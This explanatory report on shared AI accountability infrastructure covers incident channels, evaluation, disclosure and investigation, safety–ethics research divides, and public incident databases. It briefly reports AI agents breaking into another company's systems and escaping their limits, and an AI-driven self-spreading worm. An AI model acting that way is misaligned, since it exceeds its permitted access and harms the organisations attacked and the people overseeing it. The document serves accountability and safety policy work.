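# Common infrastructure for AI accountability: shared evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting for present harms and frontier risks

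## What would common infrastructure for AI accountability consist of?

Common infrastructure for AI accountability would consist of institutions, reporting channels and document formats that many developers use, for many kinds of AI risk, in place of a separate set for each. AI accountability means making the companies that build and use artificial intelligence answer for what their systems do. For example, a hiring program might reject applicants because of their race, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely on its own) might break into another company's computers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who discover such problems often do not know what to report or where. The organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on. Common infrastructure is proposed as a remedy for these failures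 in reporting.

### Information, judgement, consequence

Accountability is narrower than responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is anyone with the standing to judge, such as a court or a regulator. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies nearly the same conditions to AI systems themselves, many of which do not meet them. When designing institutions, it is more useful to treat the company as the actor, because an AI system cannot pay a fine.

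Each step depends on the one before it. A regulator that can impose large fines but has no information has nothing to judge. A company that publishes a long safety document informs the public, but it is not accountable if nobody can question what the document says.

An official version of this sequence appeared in March 2024 in Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, produced the report after asking the public how to hold AI companies to account and receiving more than 1,400 comments. The report describes accountability as a chain. Information (documents, disclosures and access to systems) supports independent evaluation, which includes audits and red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Evaluation then provides a basis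 for consequences, through liability in court, regulation or the loss of customers. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," Goodman wrote, because the value of the disclosed facts depends on whether a court, a regulator or a buyer can act on them. The report's eight recommendations included an early sketch of common infrastructure, which was central government capacity to keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, adverse incidents and audits.

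Critics objected to the cost. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) includes a statement by Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation. Omaar wanted American businesses to hire more AI engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers, and thought voluntary frameworks were more adaptable than regulation. The point about speed is fair, but it leaves open who checks whether a company has kept to a voluntary framework.

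At the federal level, the United States has since stayed close to Omaar's preference. A White House task force did not tell developers to disclose incidents immediately until October 2026, when it also assigned an official to design a process for doing so, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The day after that assignment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after an AI system escaped its limits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

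In 2024, AI auditors lacked some of the tools they needed, as well as legal backing. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people who did audits or built tools for them. Tools for evaluation were plentiful, with 184 for setting and managing standards, many of them statements of principle or checklists, and 116 for measuring performance. They found only 43 tools for discovering harms, 13 for campaigning on audit results and 2 for communicating an audit to a wider audience, and no registry of audit reports.

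A count of tools is a weak measure because one good registry could be as useful as fifty checklists. This count also stops in September 2023 and covers mostly English-language, Western tools. The interviews are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. Auditors described companies that give access only to friendly examiners, and said that laws against unauthorised computer access put outside investigators at legal risk. One said that designing the penalties should matter as much as designing the audit.

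### Flaw, hazard, near miss, incident

Databases and laws define the basic terms differently, so this section uses an invented example to define four of them. A pharmacy puts a chatbot in its app. The model behind the chatbot tends to give adult doses when parents ask about painkillers for small children.

The habit is a flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of the system. "Flaw" is the broadest of the terms and applies whether or not harm has followed.

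The habit endangers nobody while the model is on a test machine, but it creates a hazard once the app goes live and parents start asking questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines a hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

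An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a chatbot tells a father the wrong dose of medicine for his child, it is a near miss when he checks the label and pours the medicine away, and an incident when he gives the child that dose and the child falls ill.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe such events as a life cycle that runs from a condition in the system, through its exposure to the outside world, to the near miss and the harm. They count near misses as incidents, unlike the OECD. The father's story could warn the pharmacy before anyone is harmed, but the pharmacy will probably never hear it. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open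 Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

### Four parts and how they connect

An incident channel carries reports to people who can act on them and produces a dated record of what went wrong. Companies already run automatic monitors, but these miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Where the effects are small for each person but spread across many people, reports from those affected may be the only way to detect them.

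However, incident reports alone do not show the rate of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts cannot distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. Ten complaints about the pharmacy's chatbot would suggest a much higher rate of harm if a thousand parents had used it than if a million had.

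Evaluation turns anecdotes into measurements made under stated conditions. The conditions must be stated because the same model can be judged differently under different tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, opens its case for coordinated testing with this problem. Disclosure presents the results, along with the developer's other claims about its models and safety practices, in a form that lets outsiders compare them and hold the developer to them. Investigation establishes what caused a particular event and what has to change. Follow-up checks whether those changes were made.

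Each part informs the next. Incidents suggest what to test, companies should disclose the test results, and investigators can check those disclosures against the companies' own records. Their findings then inform further tests. The World Internet Conference describes nearly the same cycle and scored 24 countries on how far their governments have implemented it, using evidence published up to the end of August 2026. The last column below uses the indicator closest to each part.

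| Part | What it produces | Who needs it next | Countries with fairly stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Records of harm, near misses and flaws | Evaluators, other developers, investigators | About a quarter |
| Evaluation | Measurements under stated conditions | Developers, buyers, regulators | Under 40% (adversarial testing and auditing) |
| Disclosure | Claims that outsiders can compare | Investigators, buyers, the press | Over 40% |
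| Investigation and follow-up | Causes, required changes, later checks | Courts, regulators, evaluators | About 40% (incident response and review) |

The assessments draw on public documents, and 13 of the 24 countries are high-income, so the shares are probably higher than they would be worldwide. Even so, the weakest part is the channel for reporting incidents, through which information about real failures first enters the system.

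In the pharmacy case, the sick child's mother could fill in a single form asking for the model, the version and the app she used. Her report would go to the pharmacy, the model's developer and a public registry at the same time. Without such a form, the pharmacy would log a customer complaint and apologise, and the developer would never hear of it.

An outside evaluator follows up on the report by writing several hundred questions about children's medicines. The model gives a dangerous answer to 3% of them, as does a rival company's model that nobody had complained about. Without the evaluator, the developer could have replied that one conversation proves little, and the mother would have had no evidence to counter that.

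The developer publishes the error rate and the correction in the documentation for its next model. If it withholds them, a hospital that has built its own assistant on the old model keeps using that model.

Then an investigator asks for the internal logs and finds that the developer's staff had seen the problem before release and that the pharmacy's own instructions to the chatbot had made it worse. Both companies therefore have something to fix. Six months later the investigator tests the model with new questions, because the developer might otherwise train it to pass the published ones while the same confusion persists for some other drug. If no court, regulator or customer acts on the findings, the four parts will have produced a thorough record without holding either company accountable.

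Incident reporting has already stalled at the investigation stage. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered.

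Reporting an incident does not contain it. In slides included in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates reporting to an authority from containment and recovery, and warns against mistaking a reporting mandate for an ability to respond. Whatever the reporting requirements, someone has to switch off the pharmacy chatbot's dosing answers the same afternoon. It also may not be possible for one institution to run every part of the infrastructure. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering their mistakes.

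### Common to whom?

Infrastructure can be shared across developers, jurisdictions or kinds of risk, and a proposal can aim for one of these without the others.

One reason to share reports across developers is that some flaws affect many companies' models at once, and the person who finds one currently has to notify each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, found them inconsistent and often closed off from one another, and built a form that can send one report to many recipients. The Frontier Model Forum runs a narrower channel, through which developers exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that independent reporting must also cover agents and openly available models, which people can run on their own machines.

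For countries to share reports, an official in Helsinki must be able to understand one filed in Singapore. The OECD wrote its definitions for this purpose, but left each government free to decide which events to cover. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for exchanging reports of AI failures and near misses between countries. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway said talks among experts would follow, with no timetable.

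The disputed question is whether the same infrastructure should serve different kinds of risk. Present harms are harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or the pharmacy's bad advice. Frontier risks are possible large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a system. The World Internet Conference makes a similar distinction, finding that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable damage, while the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

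The line between present harms and frontier risks moves as AI capabilities grow and spread. An AI system that hacks into other companies on its own initiative was a standard example of a frontier risk until it happened to Hugging Face. Capabilities also spread from the leading companies' models to ones that anybody can download. Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that changes its strategy as it spreads. An institution that covered only present harms or only frontier risks would have to keep redrawing the line between them.

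Experience with incident data gives some reason to doubt that one system can hold everything. When Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, in 2018, he hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this has not happened as he had hoped. A company that records the harms its products cause creates evidence that could be used to sue it. He adds that specialists in computer security and in general safety need different things from a report, and he advises governments to begin with security incidents alone and widen the scope later. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, whereas security work protects the system from malicious outsiders, so a security report needs far more detail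 about the attacker.

This objection is a good one, but the distinction between safety and security is different from the one between present harms and frontier risks. Security problems include both frontier risks, such as the theft of a leading model's inner workings, and present harms, such as tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing an account number. McGregor's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against treating safety and security reports identically than against handling the pharmacy and the runaway agent in the same system. The harder problem is that some risks produce too few incidents to learn from. Bad medical advice will produce many, and each can provide lessons. Waiting for the first report of a catastrophe would be too dangerous, so the system would have to rely mostly on flaws, near misses and tests before release.

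## Why use the same institutions for present harms and future risks?

The people who would have to build shared institutions disagree about which harms matter most. Some researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, and many of them regard warnings about human extinction as speculation. Others think a catastrophe would be so much worse than today's harms that preventing it should come first. Whichever group is right, both need AI companies to report failures, let outsiders test their models and make verifiable claims, which is the argument in principle for building one set of institutions to serve both.

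### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Suppose a parliament is debating a rule that companies must report serious failures of their AI systems. One member supports it because chatbots are giving patients dangerous advice. Another cares less about chatbots but wants the authorities to have years of practice before a far more powerful system fails. Both can vote for the rule without agreeing on which problem matters more.

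Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling their deeper reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea from constitutional law and proposed it for AI policy. They say such agreements helped make possible the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted in 1948 without sharing a theory of where rights come from.

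Stix and Maas set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because there is no time to reason it through, and both sides must share an urgent practical problem. In 2021 the second condition relied partly on a forecast, but it is much easier to meet after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Stix and Maas support the proposal with the histories of three technologies. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The quarrel left a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas think researchers missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on safety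 standards and discussed the dangers openly, which gave policymakers a solid basis for their work. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and stayed in contact with Soviet colleagues. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

These histories suggest that experts who agree can influence governments, but they are weaker evidence that divided experts can reach agreement. The missile scientists seem to have shared their reasons as well as their goal. The Universal Declaration is closer to what AI policy would need, which is agreement between people whose reasons differ.

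Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement on policy that skips the reasons for it can break without warning, because nobody has worked out where the two sides' interests diverge. Such an agreement is also a stopgap, and if both groups rush to support one policy, they may cut short the conversation that would have led them to a better one. A careless agreement may also cover only vague principles. Nearly everyone can accept that developers should behave responsibly, but that principle commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas contrast this with a certification scheme that names its safety tests. Incident reporting faces the same danger, because it is easy to agree that companies should report serious incidents, but defining "serious" starts conflicts over thresholds, secrecy and which cases to investigate first.

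### Four questions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" make the disagreement look simpler than it is. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers use them to mean at least four different things, each a matter of degree. The table applies their four dimensions to two cases.

| Dimension | What people disagree about | Hiring software that rejects applicants because of race | AI agents that break into another company |
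|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether to focus on current systems or much more advanced ones | Ordinary software | Highly capable agents |
| Impacts | Whether to focus on immediate effects or distant ones | Lost jobs now, perhaps entrenched inequality for decades | Immediate damage |
| Certainty | Whether to focus on well-understood problems or speculative ones | Well documented | Speculative until it happened |
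| Extremity | Whether to focus on harms of every size or chiefly on very large ones | Serious for each person, spread over many | Limited so far, much worse if the target were a power grid |

The hiring software is the simpler of the two technologies, but its effects may last longer. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such long-term consequences of systems that already exist.

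The labels also make people argue with positions that nobody holds. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is weaker now that AI agents have escaped their limits and people can study the logs.

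Some of the disagreement is moral, so keeping records will not settle it. People differ on whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations, and on whether the worst-off should come first. The people running a registry do not have to take a side. They can record how capable a system was, how certain the facts are, and how bad the harm was or could have been, and let users sort the records by what they care about.

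### How present harms could feed larger ones

Stix and Maas's argument would hold even if present harms and future catastrophes were unrelated. But if present harms help to cause catastrophes, people who worry mainly about catastrophe have their own reason to track them.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses two terms from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, though it may not be able to cause one by itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could push the countries involved towards using nuclear or biological weapons.

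One of their pathways starts with social media recommendation systems, which maximise the time users spend on the site and so favour content that makes them angry. Users become more polarised, easier to mislead and less trusting of public institutions. When a dangerous pandemic arrives, fewer of them follow health advice. Another pathway starts with governments competing over AI. This rivalry raises the chance of war between nuclear powers and gives developers a reason to skimp on safety when they build more advanced systems. Neither pathway requires AI with general human-level ability.

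Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer all this as a hypothesis. They deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce the same risks, such as helping scientists respond to a pandemic, so the net effect remains unknown.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the build-up of ordinary harms can lead to catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her account, a disturbance spreads through connected systems, the effects amplify one another, and past some threshold the whole system changes state. Electricity grids can fail this way when one station's failure overloads the next.

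Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but as a thought experiment it is not evidence of how likely that is. Kasirzadeh also does not try to locate the thresholds.

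If she is right, records of fraud, fakes and outages would document present harms and also provide early measurements of an extreme risk. But incident reports would capture only part of what she describes. One report of a faked video is little evidence of whether voters still believe real ones, and trust can decline without any single event that somebody would think to report. The accumulative argument therefore supports a shared registry staffed by analysts who combine many reports with surveys and economic data.

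The argument does not cover a decisive catastrophe caused by a model that has never failed in public. Investigating present harms still gives investigators practice for that case. An investigator who has obtained logs from companies in a hundred ordinary cases will know whom to call, what to ask for and which excuses to expect in an extraordinary one.

### How far apart the researchers are

Shared institutions would need staff who understand both kinds of risk, but few researchers publish in both of the main research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety concentrates on controlling advanced systems, while AI ethics concentrates on fairness, accountability and the harms AI causes now.

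Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in the two fields. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

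They also counted how many pairs of authors could reach each other in five co-authorship steps. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. It was only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

The labels behind these numbers are rough. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keyword search on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model corrected much of this error, and two human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions to keep or drop a paper. But the keywords still determined each paper's camp, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". The method classified just over half of the repeat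 authors as "mixed".

The method itself also produces part of the result. When two people co-author a paper, its label counts towards both their scores, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same camp. The divide is probably real, but 83.1% is not a reliable measure of its size.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat each other's ideas. Their sample included 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two fields' concerns. Of the 3,536 papers with full text online, 95.4% were classified as disengaged. Another 72 presented both sets of concerns without examining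 the tensions between them, 59 engaged with the other field and built on it, and 32 confronted it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to talk, but the scores can't measure refusal. A paper on how to stop people tampering with training data counts as disengaged if it keeps to its subject. Most of the 95.4% is probably the ordinary specialisation found between any two fields.

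The scoring was also difficult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. The higher figures therefore do not come from independent judges. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had first classed as disengaged, so they could have missed some bridging work among the rest.

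Their findings on overlap matter more for common infrastructure. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, benchmarks that do not measure what they are supposed to, and weak governance. They have also developed similar remedies. Ethics researchers developed model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model, while safety researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Among the 163 papers that did more than disengage, about three-quarters from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. Another language model carried out this last analysis, and no human independently checked it.

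Interest in oversight was less balanced. Of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side, 13 discussed public oversight with knowledge and enforceable powers, including auditing and incident reporting, compared with only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side. Ethics researchers have studied audits extensively, as the 390 tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued suggest, but seldom with safety researchers.

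When testers work separately on different harms, they can miss cases where reducing one harm makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. A tester who looked only for toxic speech would have recorded an improvement.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics think that focusing on future catastrophe leads to neglect of the people AI is hurting now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the editorial, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell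 told *El País* that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, distrusts the people who warn of extinction and has pointed out that some of them have invested heavily in such companies.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the objection into steps. On their reading, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and makes politicians legislate for future systems, and that these effects distract from present harms.

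Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Technology executives were powerful before anyone discussed extinction, and in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Still, they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI may consider useless.

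One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The paper's political examples also come from a few governments and a short period. They make it unlikely that concern about catastrophe has displaced all other issues, but they don't rule out smaller effects.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in three preregistered online experiments. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. Everyone then rated various risks.

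The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and ratings of AI's ability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

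One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third study the effect disappeared, and those participants rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The second study's result was therefore probably a fluke, although reading five headlines is very different from following the news for years.

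A bigger problem is that the experiments measured worry. People can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with ten investigators has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. A shared institution would have to answer this version of the objection, which nobody appears to have tested nearly as rigorously as the survey experiments tested worry.

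Present harms can also distract from future risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall warnings during the COVID-19 pandemic that the emergency was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. A shared incident channel would receive far more complaints about chatbots than reports of agents escaping control, and staff under pressure to clear the queue could overlook the most important report.

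Price replies that in risk management, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

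Price's rule justifies including rare catastrophes in any shared system, but it doesn't determine how much of the system to devote to them. His example also supports having a shared system, because engineers whose managers overrule them need someone outside the company they can tell, whether the danger is an agent that might escape its limits or a chatbot that gets children's doses wrong.

### Who sets the priorities, and what separate fields preserve

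A common institution would have one director and one budget, so critics have reason to ask whose concerns would prevail. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on the UN's framework for governing digital technology, argues that wealthy parties in the global North have made existential risk the priority. It describes their approach as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", with colonial injustices as collateral for investment. The paper objects to ranking existential risk first without asking whose livelihoods are at stake, but it does not dismiss the risk itself.

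The same paper is nearly as critical of the usual alternative, a focus on immediate harms. It argues that this focus also fails to capture what AI could do in the global South, where manipulation may have much more severe consequences. Kenya, for example, suffered misinformation campaigns before today's language models existed. Merging AI safety and AI ethics could therefore reconcile two groups of researchers in rich countries and still leave out most of the world.

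Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to remove the boundary between the two fields. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and the concentration of wealth. Researchers could then judge each project on its merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that boundaries matter because they influence who gets funding and whom politicians treat as experts. For the same reason, some people in the smaller or poorer field might prefer to keep the boundary. In a merged field, they would have to compete for money and attention under standards that others might set.

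Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a related danger, that one side will cite the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. They suggest that funding may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields, but did not study whether it is. Kasirzadeh's affiliations include Google DeepMind.

The objection about money is a good one. A broader definition of safety does not address it, but rules could address part of it. A shared institution could reserve money for investigating present harms, give board seats to people affected by AI systems, and publish how many cases of each kind it took up and turned down. Outsiders could then see whether one side's priorities had taken over.

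Even with fair funding, merging the safety and ethics communities could weaken their research methods. Safety researchers attack models to find weaknesses and study their internal workings. Ethics researchers interview the people a system affects, involve them in its design and measure whether it treats some groups worse than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think forcing these approaches together could dilute both, and Stix and Maas do not want the communities to merge fully either.

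People working on present harms and people working on future risks can share infrastructure without merging their fields, just as heart surgeons and cancer specialists use the same hospital records without adopting each other's treatments. But the design of a form affects what people can report. If a form requires the name and version of the model, a security researcher who has found a way past the model's safeguards can complete it, but a woman who has lost her housing benefit and only suspects that a computer made the decision cannot. To serve both, a common form would have to accept reports from people who can't name the system that harmed them.

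## How would a shared channel for AI incidents and flaws work?

Four public collections record how AI systems have gone wrong: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker. Adding an entry to one of them does not by itself alert anyone who could fix the problem. The collections also depend heavily on journalists, so they usually miss failures that the press doesn't cover. A shared channel would have to collect those failures too, and send each report to people who can act on it.

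### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, publishes rules for its editors. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They need a source that describes the event, but they don't investigate whether the allegation is true. They add later articles or lawsuits about the event to the same record.

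Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors record a case in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot notices the fault and stops itself. This excludes the many cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, though an engineer might want to know how often that happens.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Editors had added 148 records since the beginning of May. Twenty-five of the new records concerned political influence, and 14 of those came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local news. Other small countries may have just as many fakes that go unrecorded because no editor is looking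 for them.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes its repository as an independent public-interest project. Anyone can submit an entry, and the repository covers simpler algorithms as well as AI. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. An undated beSpacific notice, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts the collection at more than 1,000 entries, but that figure is probably old.

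The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is almost entirely automated. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated news, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains.

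In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,700 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference comes from what its software classifies as a hazard. On 5 December the list included a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, and a cryptocurrency company's new fund for defending against AI-assisted code-breaking. Neither entry involved a particular system coming close to hurting anyone, though policymakers may want to know about both. The list also had two entries, dated a day apart, on warnings by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, whose name was spelled differently in each.

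*How is AI harming us*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a tracker that uses a language model to label 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. The team has spot-checked the labels but has not finished a systematic validation. The tracker is useful for sorting the older database, but it adds no events of its own, so citing both as separate evidence counts the same incidents twice.

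### How press coverage distorts the record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that databases that rely on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. A fake video of a celebrity is easy to report on, while a woman whose loan application an algorithm wrongly rejects may never learn that an algorithm was involved. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating video, voices or images account for about half of the reported incidents in the tracker's data. The share is probably this high because their harms are unusually visible, rather than because they cause half of all harm from AI.

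Failures before release are even rarer in the data. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of reported incidents as occurring before deployment. Developers run many of their most worrying tests at that stage, so these collections are a poor source of information on frontier risks.

News reports of AI incidents also arrive late. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They chose these vehicles because California requires companies that test them to report collisions, and records how far the vehicles drive. Researchers can therefore compare collisions per mile with the pattern in press reports. Abraham and colleagues concluded that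 statistical models of press-based counts could not determine risk by themselves, and recommended that panels of experts interpret them. For most other uses of AI, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven.

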